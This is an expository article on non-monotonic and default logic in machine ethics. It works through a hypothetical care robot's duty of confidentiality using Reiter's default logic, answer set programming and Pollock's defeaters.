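# Non-monotonic logic and defeasible reasoning in machine ethics and autonomous decision-making

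## Why moral rules with exceptions need a different logic

Non-monotonic logic is a family of formal logics for reasoning with rules that hold in general but have exceptions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety flies, and will withdraw that inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call an inference defeasible if further information can lead the reasoner to withdraw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) lists medical diagnosis and much scientific reasoning as examples.

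Many moral and legal rules have exceptions. People ought to keep their promises, though usually not when keeping one would lead to someone's death. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines' behavior toward people ethically acceptable, adopted non-monotonic logics for this reason. A robot that works without supervision will sooner or later meet an exceptional case, so it needs a way to follow a rule in ordinary cases and set it aside when an exception applies.

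In deontic logic, the logic of duties, an act is obligatory if the agent ought to do it, prohibited if the agent ought not to do it, and permitted if it is not prohibited. In most deontic logics, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so no act can be both obligatory and prohibited. O(p) means "it ought to be the case that p".

### What classical logic does with an exception

Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematical proof, is monotonic: adding premises never removes a conclusion. If Σ and Σ′ are any sets of premises and φ is a conclusion, then

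if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ.

In mathematics this is just what one wants. Nobody has to recheck the Pythagorean theorem after learning something new about prime numbers.

Now take the rule "keep what people tell you in confidence" and give it to a home-care robot. The obvious encoding covers every piece of information x:

Confided(x) → O(¬Tell(x)).

An elderly woman tells the robot in confidence that she has stopped taking her heart medication, and then her doctor calls to ask how she is. Most people would want the robot to have a second rule, that it ought to speak when silence puts a life at risk: Danger(x) → O(Tell(x)). Both rules apply, so the robot derives that it ought to tell the doctor and that it ought not to, which is a contradiction under the assumption above. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot can also derive that it ought to unplug the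 telephone. Learning more about the danger does not help, because in a monotonic logic no new fact can remove the conclusion that it ought not to tell the doctor. *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents* describes the same problem with a truth-telling rule and its exception, which contradict each other because the general rule applies in every situation.

One could keep the first rule and throw out the second. That restores consistency, and the robot stays silent while the woman's health fails.

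The other classical option is to write the exceptions into the premise:

Confided(x) ∧ ¬Danger(x) ∧ ¬Consent(x) ∧ ¬CourtOrder(x) ∧ … → O(¬Tell(x)).

This version produces no contradiction, but somebody has to replace the dots. Even if somebody could, the robot must still prove each negated condition before it can conclude anything from the rule. Suppose the woman confides that she is planning a surprise party for her daughter. The robot has heard of no danger and no court order, but it cannot prove that there is none, so it cannot derive a duty to keep quiet about the party. Each exception that a designer adds gives the robot one more thing to prove, which makes the rule weaker in the everyday cases for which people wanted it.

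A default rule, or default, avoids this problem by letting the robot draw a conclusion unless it knows of something that counts against it. The robot can conclude O(¬Tell(x)) from Confided(x) without first ruling out every emergency, so it keeps quiet about the party. In the medication case, it knows of the danger, so it does not draw the conclusion, or withdraws it if it already has. These logics are called non-monotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

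People reason like this all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a travel agent who looks for a direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none in the database, and tells the client that none exists. The agent assumes that the database lists every flight. If it doesn't, the answer may be false even though everything in the database is true. In classical logic, a valid argument with true premises never has a false conclusion. A defeasible logic gives up that guarantee so that people can draw usable conclusions from incomplete information.

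Giving up monotony does not mean that anything goes, and logicians have looked for weaker principles to put in its place. With Σ |~ φ for "φ follows defeasibly from Σ", the most widely accepted one is Cautious Monotony:

if Σ |~ φ and Σ |~ ψ, then Σ ∪ {φ} |~ ψ.

A reasoner should be able to add conclusions to its premises without losing any of its other conclusions. If the robot has inferred by default both that the party will be at the woman's house and that it should keep the secret, it should still draw the second conclusion when it treats the first as a fact.

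Rational Monotony is stronger. It lets ψ survive the addition of any φ whose negation the reasoner had not already inferred:

if Σ |~ ψ and not Σ |~ ¬φ, then Σ ∪ {φ} |~ ψ.

Rational Monotony is controversial, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker published a counterexample to it in 1994. The robot infers a duty of silence from the confidence alone, but would drop that duty if it learned of a danger. Under Rational Monotony, this is possible only if the robot had already inferred by default that there was no danger. A robot designed to follow the principle therefore presumes safety whenever it keeps a secret, while one designed without it can keep the secret without concluding anything about danger.

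### Ross's prima facie duties

Moral philosophers described overridable duties half a century before logicians formalized them. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross considers a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Ross thought the man should clearly break it, and that both leading theories of his day misdescribed why. Immanuel Kant had held that duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth may not be broken to relieve distress. G. E. Moore held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so the promise matters only through its consequences.

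Ross argues against Moore with an example in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing. If only consequences mattered, the person who made the promise ought to break it. Ross thinks few people would agree, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise.

Ross's own account rests on prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it the agent's actual duty if it had no other morally significant feature. Ross lists duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, but does not claim that the list is complete. He compares these duties to forces. Gravitation gives a body a tendency to move in a certain direction, but how the body actually moves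 depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, having made a promise is always a reason to keep it, but never settles the matter by itself. Ross admitted that the term "prima facie" is unfortunate because it suggests a first impression that may be illusory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) stresses that he meant an objective fact about the situation, a consideration for or against the act that the agent has to weigh with the rest.

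Ross's idea of a prima facie duty is probably the closest thing in moral philosophy to a default rule. One feature of a case supports a conclusion about what to do, and the conclusion stands unless another feature outweighs it. The match is imperfect because a prima facie duty still counts after it has been outweighed. Once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, the rule that birds fly no longer has any bearing on whether Tweety flies. But when a man breaks a promise to a friend to prevent an accident, Ross holds that the man will rightly feel compunction and ought to make it up to his friend somehow. A logic that merely cancels the outweighed obligation leaves out both the compunction and the duty to make amends.

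Ross also denies that any principle determines the right act when duties conflict. He grants that some duties are normally more stringent than others. Not harming people generally comes before helping them, and keeping a promise generally comes before an act of benevolence unless the promise is trivial and the good at stake is very large. Beyond that, the agent studies the situation and forms a considered opinion, much as a reader judges a poem's overall beauty without deducing it from the poem's merits and faults. Ross answers the complaint that this leaves people without guidance by saying that Moore's followers are no better off, since they have no principle for weighing knowledge against pleasure. That may be a fair answer to Moore, but it is of little use to a programmer, who has to give the machine a definite procedure.

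### Principles written in, behavior learned from examples

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) divides work in machine ethics roughly into two camps. In a top-down approach, the designers implement a particular ethical theory, so that the machine acts in accordance with its principles. In a bottom-up approach, the machine develops its moral behavior through learning or experience, and nobody states the principles in advance. The distinction was already in use by 2005, when the contents list of a symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005) included a paper on bottom-up and top-down ways of modeling human moral faculties.

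Default rules look like a top-down tool, and most early work used them that way. Dyoub and colleagues favor logic because ethical rules allow exceptions, which non-monotonic logics can represent, and because a person can read a logical rule and see why the machine acted as it did. They say statistical learning systems tend to be opaque and to need a great many examples. But they think both approaches have weaknesses and argue for combining them, as some programs already had. One of these, W.D., is named after Ross. It takes his prima facie duties as given and learns from example dilemmas which action to prefer.

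### How the logic came to ethics

The founders of non-monotonic logic wanted computers to reason with common sense and were not thinking about ethics. In the late 1970s, several of them concluded that classical logic was not enough for this. John McCarthy proposed circumscription, which assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle developed their own non-monotonic logic, and Raymond Reiter devised default logic, which adds default rules to classical inference. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a whole issue to the new formalisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers now regard that issue as the field's coming of age.

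In the 1990s, the philosopher John Horty interpreted statements of obligation as default rules. Two conflicting obligations then lead to two acceptable, internally consistent sets of conclusions, whereas in standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction.

Proposals aimed at machines followed about a decade later. The first started from Kant, who seems an unpromising source. His categorical imperative tells people to act only on a maxim, a personal rule of action, that they could will as a universal law. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), by the philosopher Thomas Powers, considers three ways a computer might apply this test. It could check maxims only for consistency and deduce actions directly from the facts. It could use non-monotonic logic, so that circumstances can defeat a maxim. Or it could fit each new maxim into the body of those it already accepts, as people revise their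 beliefs. Powers's earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, concedes that the first approach might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims and so rule out very little. Dyoub and colleagues note that Powers treats all three approaches abstractly and implements none of them.

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) presented running programs based on a dispute between Kant and the writer Benjamin Constant over whether one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, set the case in occupied France, where the hidden friend is wanted by the Gestapo. He wrote the programs in answer set programming, a form of logic programming with negation as failure, which means that a program treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. A solver then computes every acceptable set of conclusions.

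The first program follows an Aristotelian idea and avoids the action with the worst consequences. Ganascia initially told it only that lying and murder are bad. In half of the resulting sets the speaker lies, and in the other half he tells the truth and his friend dies. When Ganascia added that a lie is better than a murder, every set in which the speaker tells the truth disappeared. The Kantian program does not need this ranking. It extends the speaker's maxim to everybody and rules out lying, because nobody could be trusted if everyone were allowed to lie. The speaker therefore denounces his friend, a result that Ganascia expects many people to reject.

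Constant's position is the one that uses defaults. It holds that one ought to tell the truth unless the person asking does not deserve it, and every set the solver returns for it contains the lie. As Ganascia points out, nobody had to state explicitly that lying is better than denouncing a friend. But the rule for deciding who deserves the truth compares the worst consequence of telling it with a lie, so the exception still depends on a ranking of outcomes. The program is also given as a fact that the truth will lead to murder. *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* (2007), Ganascia's journal article on the same material, makes the suitably modest claim that the exercise clarifies the assumptions of each theory and lets a solver work out the consequences.

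The designers of any defeasible system for moral or legal rules have to answer three questions, which these programs raised for a single dilemma: what follows by default from the facts at hand, which further facts defeat that conclusion, and which rule takes priority when two rules support incompatible actions. Even if the care robot has good rules about confidences and danger to life, it will have two acceptable sets of conclusions if its designers have not answered the third question. As in Ganascia's first program, it calls the doctor in one set and says nothing in the other.

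## How default logic draws a conclusion

Raymond Reiter's default logic is one of the best-known formal accounts of how a reasoner draws a definite set of conclusions from general rules and incomplete facts. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) treats any conclusion drawn by default as a belief that later observations may modify or overturn. Most of what a care robot concludes about the people it looks after can be revised in this way.

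### Rules, theories and extensions

A default has three parts:

(α : β) / γ.

If the reasoner has established the prerequisite α and can assume the justification β without contradicting anything it accepts, it may infer the conclusion γ. The word "justification" is slightly misleading, because the reasoner needs only the absence of a proof of ¬β, not evidence for β.

Suppose a woman tells her care robot in confidence that she has started driving again. The robot's designers have given it two defaults:

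δ₁ = (Confided : Secret) / Secret

δ₂ = (Danger : ¬Secret) / ¬Secret

Confided means that she told the robot something in confidence, Danger means that a third party is in danger, and Secret means that the robot keeps the matter to itself. For simplicity, Secret describes what the robot does rather than its duties.

A default theory is a pair (W, D), where W is the set of known facts and D the set of defaults. An extension is a set of conclusions that a reasoner could reasonably reach from the theory. It contains all the facts and everything that follows from its members in classical logic. It also contains the conclusion of every default that applies, and nothing that lacks this kind of support. A default applies if its prerequisite is in the extension and the negation of its justification is not.

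Reiter's definition makes this exact. For any set of sentences S, let G(S) be the smallest set that meets three conditions:

1. W ⊆ G(S).
2. G(S) contains every classical consequence of its members.
3. If (α : β) / γ is in D, α ∈ G(S) and ¬β ∉ S, then γ ∈ G(S).

A set E is an extension of (W, D) if and only if G(E) = E.

One can think of S as a guess about what the reasoner will end up believing. G builds a set of beliefs starting from the facts and uses S only to check justifications. If the resulting set equals S, then S is a fixed point of G and therefore an extension.

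At first the robot knows only that the woman confided in it, so W = {Confided}. Th(X) is the set of everything that follows classically from X. Our guess for an extension is Th({Confided, Secret}). The guess does not contain ¬Secret, so δ₁ applies and adds Secret. δ₂ adds nothing because its prerequisite, Danger, is missing. The result equals the guess, so the guess is an extension.

Other guesses fail because the rebuilt set differs from the guess. If the robot guesses Th({Confided}), which leaves open whether to keep the secret, δ₁ still adds Secret, so the rebuilt set is larger. If it guesses Th({Confided, Danger, ¬Secret}), the guess blocks δ₁, but no fact or default supplies Danger, so the rebuilt set is only Th({Confided}). Requiring G(S) to be the smallest such set excludes Danger when nothing supports it. The theory has exactly one extension, and in it the robot keeps the secret.

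### Adding the danger

The robot now learns that the woman has been having blackouts at the wheel and that she drives her grandson to school. Its designers have programmed it to record this as Danger, so W = {Confided, Danger}. The theory has two extensions:

E₁ = Th({Confided, Danger, Secret})

E₂ = Th({Confided, Danger, ¬Secret})

In E₁, δ₁ adds Secret, which contradicts the justification of δ₂. In E₂, the conclusion of δ₂ contradicts the justification of δ₁. The theory gives no basis for choosing between the two extensions.

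The designers can fix this by writing the exception into the justification of the first default:

δ₁′ = (Confided : Secret ∧ ¬Danger) / Secret.

E₁ is no longer a fixed point, because it contains Danger and therefore the negation of Secret ∧ ¬Danger, which blocks δ₁′. Only E₂ remains, so the robot does not keep the secret. Ranking δ₂ above δ₁ would have the same effect. When the robot knows only that the woman confided in it, δ₁′ still gives it Secret. That extension does not contain ¬Danger, because the robot has only checked that it can assume safety without contradiction.

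Unlike the classical rule with its exceptions written into the premise, δ₁′ does not require the robot to prove that nobody is in danger.

δ₁ is a normal default because its justification and conclusion are the same. δ₁′ is semi-normal, meaning its justification implies the conclusion but may also contain more, such as ¬Danger.

### Why the definition looks ahead

Reiter checks justifications against the finished set of conclusions, even though the reasoner does not have that set yet. Checking each justification against the robot's current beliefs would be simpler, but it produces errors when one default supports an exception to another.

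Suppose the robot knows about the blackouts but has to infer the danger using another default, δ₃ = (Blackouts : Danger) / Danger. W is now {Confided, Blackouts}. A robot that applies its defaults one at a time might begin with δ₁′. It has not yet inferred any danger, so it concludes Secret, and then it applies δ₃ and concludes Danger. It now believes Secret because of an assumption that it has since contradicted. If it had started with δ₃, it would have concluded ¬Secret. The order in which someone entered the rules would therefore determine what the robot tells the doctor.

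Reiter's definition rules out the set {Confided, Blackouts, Danger, Secret}. The justification of δ₁′ fails in this finished set, so nothing supports Secret and the set is not a fixed point. The only extension contains Danger and ¬Secret, whatever the order of the rules.

However, the definition of an extension is circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it gives no step-by-step way to construct one. One has to guess a set and then verify it. A program can do this by trying the defaults in different orders and discarding every run in which a later conclusion contradicts an earlier justification.

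### Theories with no extension

Sometimes every guess fails. Suppose a designer wants the doctor to hear about any danger he doesn't yet know of, and writes

(Danger : ¬DoctorKnows) / DoctorKnows.

Suppose Danger is the only fact. If an extension contained DoctorKnows, the default could not apply, and nothing else would support DoctorKnows. If it did not contain DoctorKnows, the default would apply and add it. So there is no extension. The designer was thinking of two times, before and after the robot calls the doctor, but used the same statement for both. As long as the theory contains this default and Danger is a fact, it has no extension, so the robot has no acceptable set of conclusions, even about matters unrelated to the doctor.

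That mistake is easy to spot, but others are not. Consider three rules for the robot's chores: recharge unless you are fetching medicine, fetch medicine unless you are answering the door, and answer the door unless you are recharging. As semi-normal defaults with no prerequisite, they are

( : Recharge ∧ ¬Fetch) / Recharge

( : Fetch ∧ ¬Answer) / Fetch

( : Answer ∧ ¬Recharge) / Answer

If the robot recharges, it does not answer the door. Then nothing stops it from fetching medicine, but if it does, the rule for recharging no longer applies. The same thing happens if we start with either of the other chores. If the robot does none of them, all three defaults apply. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and different people might well have written them.

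A theory with only normal defaults always has an extension. One can be built by starting from the facts and repeatedly adding the conclusion of any default whose prerequisite holds and whose conclusion is consistent with everything accepted so far, until nothing new can be added. If the facts are consistent, the set stays consistent throughout. A normal default's justification is the same as its conclusion, so applying the default puts its justification in the set. A consistent set cannot also contain the negation of that justification, so later steps never undermine earlier ones. If a default's prerequisite holds at the end but its conclusion is not in the set, the conclusion must contradict the set, so the default does not apply and the finished set is a fixed point.

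Normal defaults are safer for this reason, but they cannot express an exception such as "unless there is a danger", which is why the robot had two extensions before its designers rewrote the first default. A designer who writes exceptions into the rules leaves fewer conflicts unresolved but risks having no extension. Witold Łukaszewicz proposed a version of default logic in 1988 that avoids this risk. The reasoner records the justifications it has relied on and rejects any later default that would contradict one of them. Every theory then has an extension, and normal theories keep the same extensions as before. The chore example has three extensions, one for each chore, so the robot will act, but it may recharge before it deals with the medicine.

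### What to believe when there are several extensions

The original normal defaults give the robot one extension in which it keeps the woman's secret and one in which it doesn't. *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty, 2002) describes three policies for such cases.

The robot could pick an extension arbitrarily and act on it. People often do this when the evidence conflicts, and Horty thinks it can be sensible. But two identical robots with identical information might then treat the same confidence differently, and so might one robot on different days. This would be hard to explain to the woman or her family.

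The robot could instead accept every statement that holds in at least one extension. Logicians call both policies credulous. Under the second, the robot accepts both Secret and ¬Secret, but not their conjunction, since no extension contains it. The robot cannot act on both statements, but the list of credulous conclusions may still be useful to a designer because it shows every course of action that the rules can consistently support. The designer can then choose among them on other grounds.

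A skeptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension. Its conclusions are consistent if the facts are consistent and an extension exists. If no extension exists, every statement counts as a skeptical conclusion, because there is no extension in which it fails to hold. A program that reasons skeptically therefore has to check first that an extension exists.

In the driving case, skepticism leaves the robot with neither Secret nor ¬Secret. A historian could reasonably suspend judgment indefinitely, but the robot has a doctor on the telephone, and if it says nothing while undecided, it has in effect kept the secret. The designers still need to decide what the robot should do when its rules do not settle the matter.

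Skeptical reasoning in Reiter's logic also violates Cautious Monotony, the principle that a reasoner should be able to add its conclusions to its premises without losing any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample with two normal defaults, ( : p) / p and (p ∨ q : ¬p) / ¬p. With no facts, the only extension is Th({p}), which also contains p ∨ q. If p ∨ q is then added as a fact, the second default can apply without p, and Th({p ∨ q, ¬p}) becomes another extension. The skeptical reasoner can no longer conclude p. A robot that stores its conclusions as facts could lose other conclusions in this way without learning anything new.

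### Floating conclusions

Two extensions can contain the same statement for conflicting reasons. Logicians call such a statement a floating conclusion. A skeptic should accept it under the usual definition of skeptical reasoning, but Horty thinks a skeptic may reasonably refuse.

Horty imagines that both his parents are about to die, each with half a million dollars, and that he wants to put a large deposit on a yacht. He will lose the deposit unless he inherits from at least one of them. His brother, who is extremely reliable, writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to Horty. His sister, equally reliable, writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to Horty. Treating each letter as a default gives two extensions, and Horty inherits half a million dollars in both. The question is whether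 he should pay the deposit.

Horty thinks he may reasonably decline to conclude that he will inherit, and most of the people he has informally asked share his suspicion. At least one of the letters must be wrong, so both might be, and he might inherit nothing. As a test, he suggests supposing that the brother's letter comes first and you are confident that Horty will inherit, then asking whether the sister's letter makes you less confident. If it does, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on the same argument in every extension, even though both letters support it.

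A care robot could easily face the same problem. The woman's daughter says she gave her mother the daily pill at breakfast and nobody gave her one at dinner. The son says nobody gave her one at breakfast and he gave it to her at dinner. One extension accepts the daughter's account and the other accepts the son's, so in both the woman has had exactly one pill, although she may actually have had two or none.

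Some people object that the yacht example works only because the deposit is large, and many of them would pay a one-dollar deposit. Horty calls the objection intriguing and points out that accepting it would change what a non-monotonic logic is for. The logic would have to sort statements by how well the premises support them, rather than just into those that follow and those that don't. He made a similar point in 1994, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He wrote that floating conclusions are acceptable when the value of drawing conclusions is high relative to the harm of being wrong, and that one should avoid them "when the cost of error rises". On this view, the robot may rely on the two reports if the pill is a vitamin but not if it is a blood thinner. The logic of the two cases is identical, so the designers have to specify separately how harmful each error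 would be.

Henry Prakken, a researcher in law and artificial intelligence, argues in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* that Horty misidentifies the problem. He says the examples leave out a rule that readers supply for themselves: when two witnesses contradict each other, neither testimony is a good reason to believe what the witness says. With that rule added, the reports about the pill no longer support anything, so there is no floating conclusion. Prakken wants to keep floating conclusions for other cases. A man born in the Netherlands with a Norwegian name is probably either Dutch or Norwegian, and he probably likes ice skating in either case. The conflict about his nationality does not discredit the generalizations that Dutch people and Norwegians like ice skating.

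In *On Floating Conclusions*, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023) compare ten examples and propose accepting floating conclusions by default, except when the conflict discredits the sources, as with the pill, or when a compromise is possible. Horty's example of a compromise is Carol, who works in College Park, Maryland, while her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia. People tend to live where they work and where their spouses live, so in one extension she lives in College Park and in another she lives in Alexandria. But the couple may well live in Washington, between the two. The proposal fits the examples, though Schuster and colleagues tested it only against their own judgments and those of people they asked informally, mostly academics.

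I find nothing in default logic that would let a robot apply such a policy, because its extensions contain statements without the arguments that led to them. Horty makes this point too. The designers would need a system that also stores the arguments and can check whether a conclusion has the same support in each extension. Or they could follow Prakken and write the rule about contradictory witnesses into the theory, and the robot would then conclude that it ought to look in the pillbox.

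### How long it takes

In 1992 Georg Gottlob worked out how hard it is to answer three questions about a default theory in propositional logic, which has no variables or quantifiers:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does the theory have an extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given statement in at least one extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given statement in every extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

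A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. In Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, checking a proposed solution may itself require solving NP problems. One would expect this from Reiter's definition, because the reasoner guesses which defaults apply and then has to establish that their justifications are consistent with everything else, and checking consistency in propositional logic is already NP-complete. Π₂ᵖ contains the same problems as Σ₂ᵖ with the "yes" and "no" answers exchanged. Most computer scientists believe that the complete problems for Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are harder than any in NP, though nobody has proved it.

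Restricting the form of the rules does not always make reasoning easier. *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* (Stillman, 1992) showed that deciding whether an extension exists is as hard for semi-normal theories as for default theories in general. With normal defaults an extension always exists, but finding out what the extensions contain is still just as hard. In first-order logic, which has variables and quantifiers, no algorithm can answer all such questions. A designer can avoid that problem by limiting the robot to a finite list of people and facts.

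The number of ways to resolve conflicts between rules can make default logic too slow for a machine that has to act in time. A theory with n unrelated conflicts like the one between δ₁ and δ₂ has 2ⁿ extensions, so twenty conflicts produce more than a million. Gottlob's results concern the worst case, and a robot with a few dozen rules and two or three conflicts will probably answer quickly. But its designers cannot infer that it will still be fast after they add another hundred rules.

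They also have to decide what the robot does if time runs out. One extension without Secret is enough to show that Secret is not a skeptical conclusion. To show that it is one, the robot must rule out every such extension. Even if the first ten extensions it finds all contain Secret, an eleventh might not. If the robot has to stop searching then, it should not act as though it had finished. It might instead tell the doctor that it will call back.

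### The same example in answer set programming

Designers who want to run default rules on a computer often use answer set programming. The two original defaults, with both facts, look like this:

```
confided.
danger.
secret  :- confided, not -secret.
-secret :- danger, not secret.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The minus sign is strong negation, so "-secret" means that the robot does not keep the secret. The word "not" is negation as failure, so the third line lets the program conclude that the robot keeps the secret if the woman confided in it and the program cannot prove "-secret". This is the default δ₁ in another notation.

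An answer set is the counterpart of an extension, and one finds it by the same method of guessing and checking. One starts with a candidate set S, deletes every rule that contains "not p" for some p in S, and erases the parts that begin with "not" from the remaining rules. This leaves the reduct, a program without negation as failure. One then derives its consequences by applying its rules until nothing new appears. If the consequences are exactly S, and S contains no contradiction, S is an answer set.

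For the candidate {confided, danger, secret}, the last rule contains "not secret", so it goes. The third rule loses its "not" part:

```
confided.
danger.
secret :- confided.
```

This program yields confided, danger and secret, which matches the candidate, so the candidate is an answer set. The same steps show that {confided, danger, -secret} is also an answer set. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern, in which two rules block each other, an even loop. Programmers use it to generate alternative possibilities.

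To settle the conflict, the designers can write exceptions. A strong exception supports the opposite conclusion, as the danger to the grandson does. A weak exception only stops the default from applying. The woman's consent is a good example, because if she tells the robot that it may talk about her driving, it no longer has to keep the secret but has no reason to tell anybody either. (The distinction is close to the one that philosophers draw between rebutting and undercutting defeaters.) The following program has one exception of each kind:

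```
confided.
secret    :- confided, not exception, not -secret.
exception :- consent.
-secret   :- danger.
```

The first candidate answer set for the program as it stands is {confided, secret}. It contains neither "exception" nor "-secret", so the second rule becomes "secret :- confided". The last two rules stay in the reduct but produce nothing, since there is no consent and no danger. The reduct yields {confided, secret} again, so this is an answer set.

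Now add "danger." as a fact and try {confided, danger, secret}. The second rule again becomes "secret :- confided", but the last rule now produces "-secret", so the reduct yields a contradiction and the candidate fails. With {confided, danger, -secret}, the second rule disappears and the reduct yields exactly the candidate. Each combination of facts has a single answer set:

| Facts besides confided | What the program adds | Result |
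|---|---|---|
| none | secret | The robot keeps the secret. |
| consent | exception | The rules do not settle the matter. |
| danger | -secret | The robot does not keep the secret. |
| consent and danger | exception, -secret | The robot does not keep the secret. |

Checking a candidate answer set is quick because it only requires looking up whether certain items are in a set, whereas default logic may need a full consistency proof. Deciding whether an answer set exists is still slow in the worst case. For programs like these, with finitely many rules and no variables, the problem is NP-complete, one level below default logic in the polynomial hierarchy.

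In the first row of the table, the robot had no information that the roads were safe. The program had no proof of danger, and it treats an unproved danger as no danger. More generally, Gupta and colleagues state that if a program has no information about p, "not p" is true and "-p" is false. Negation as failure therefore gives the same result whether the robot checked for danger and found none or never checked at all.

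John McCarthy's standard example is a school bus at a railway crossing. A rule that requires only "not train" would let the bus cross even when the driver hasn't looked. The rule should require "-train", which means positive information that no train is coming. The care robot's designers could likewise add "-danger" to the conditions for keeping a secret. But then the robot would again need proof of safety before keeping any secret, which is the problem default rules were meant to solve.

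They do not have to make the same choice for every fact. The rule

```
-consent :- not consent.
```

lets the program conclude that there is no consent if it has no record of any. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, includes this closed-world assumption among the kinds of default reasoning he surveys. It is reasonable here if the robot records every permission the woman gives, because the record is then complete. No one keeps a complete record of the dangers to other people, so the same rule for danger would have much less to recommend it.

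## What defeaters are and how they block a rule

In the care robot's program, a danger to somebody else made the robot reveal the woman's secret, whereas her consent only removed its duty to keep quiet. Both are defeaters, considerations that stop a default from yielding its conclusion. The usual classification of defeaters comes from John Pollock, an American philosopher who worked on defeasible reasoning for decades and built a program, OSCAR, to carry it out.

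### Rebutting and undercutting

Suppose that P is a defeasible reason to believe Q. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls R a rebutting defeater if R is a reason to deny Q, and an undercutting defeater if R is a reason to deny that P would be true only if Q were true. His example is an object that looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If a friend who has seen it in daylight tells you that it is white, you have a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that red lights are shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater, because red light can make things look red when they are not. Learning about the lights removes your reason for thinking that the object is red, but it gives you no evidence that the object is some other color, since red things look red in red light too.

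The duty of secrecy has defeaters of both kinds. When the woman asks her robot to tell nobody about her blackouts at the wheel, her request is a reason to keep quiet. The danger to her grandson is a reason to tell, so it rebuts the duty. Now suppose she says to the robot, "Tell no one, but I never loved my husband," and the robot later finds the same words in the script of a play she is rehearsing. The script gives the robot no reason to repeat the line, but it undercuts the duty because a request for silence does not bind the listener if it is only part of a play.

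An undercutting defeater does not dispute the premise. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines that Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and that Simon, a reliable informant, says Herbert is incompetent. Simon gives you no reason to doubt that Herbert made the report, or to think the report is false, since Herbert may be right by accident. The robot's designers therefore must define their premise carefully. If "Confided" means that the woman sincerely entrusted the robot with something, the script shows that the premise was false. If it means only that she said the words, which is all a microphone can pick up, the premise is true and the robot needs an undercutting defeater.

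The two kinds of defeater call for different behavior. When the danger to the grandson rebuts the duty of secrecy, the robot has a reason to speak and should normally tell the doctor. Its reason for silence still counts, as W. D. Ross thought outweighed duties do, so it should tell him only what he needs to know and explain itself to the woman afterwards. When the script undercuts the duty, the woman's request gives the robot no reason for silence, but the script gives it no reason to speak either. A robot that treated every defeater as a rebuttal would take the script as a reason to speak and tell the neighbors that the woman never loved her husband. If it instead treated every defeater as undercutting, it would conclude that it may stay silent about the danger to the grandson.

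In a rebuttal, each reason also counts against the other. If the danger is a reason not to stay silent, the request for silence is a reason not to tell, and somebody has to decide which matters more. Undercutting works in only one direction, because the woman's request is no evidence against the existence of the script. The designers therefore do not have to rank the request against the script.

### Defeasible logic

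In the 1980s the philosopher Donald Nute began to develop a family of logics that include a type of rule whose only function is to block conclusions. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, set out the version that has received the most attention. A theory in this logic has five ingredients:

- Facts are statements that nobody disputes, such as "Ethel is an emu".
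- Strict rules, written with →, have no exceptions. Emus are birds.
- Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, give way to contrary evidence. Birds typically fly.
- Defeaters, written with ⇝, can block a conclusion but cannot support one. If an animal is heavy, it might not be able to fly.
- A superiority relation, written with >, ranks rules that have opposite conclusions. The designers have to supply it.

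"Defeater" is here the name of a type of rule, which is narrower than Pollock's use of the word. "Defeater rule" avoids the confusion.

The care robot's theory might look like this:

r₁: asked ⇒ secret

r₂: danger ⇒ ¬secret

r₃: blackouts ⇒ danger

r₄: script ⇝ ¬secret

r₂ > r₁

Here "asked" means that the woman asked the robot to tell nobody, and "script" means that she was reading from a play. A proof is a list of tagged statements in which each line depends only on earlier ones. The tag +Δq means that q follows from facts and strict rules alone, and −Δq means that the robot has shown that it does not. In the same way, +∂q means that q is defeasibly provable, and −∂q means that the robot has shown that it is not. If ~q is the opposite of q, the robot may add +∂q to a proof that already contains +Δq, or one that meets three conditions:

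1. There is a strict or defeasible rule for q, and the proof contains +∂a for each of its premises a.
2. The proof contains −Δ~q.
3. For every rule s for ~q, including defeater rules, either the proof contains −∂a for some premise a of s, or there is a strict or defeasible rule t for q such that t > s and the proof contains +∂a for each premise a of t.

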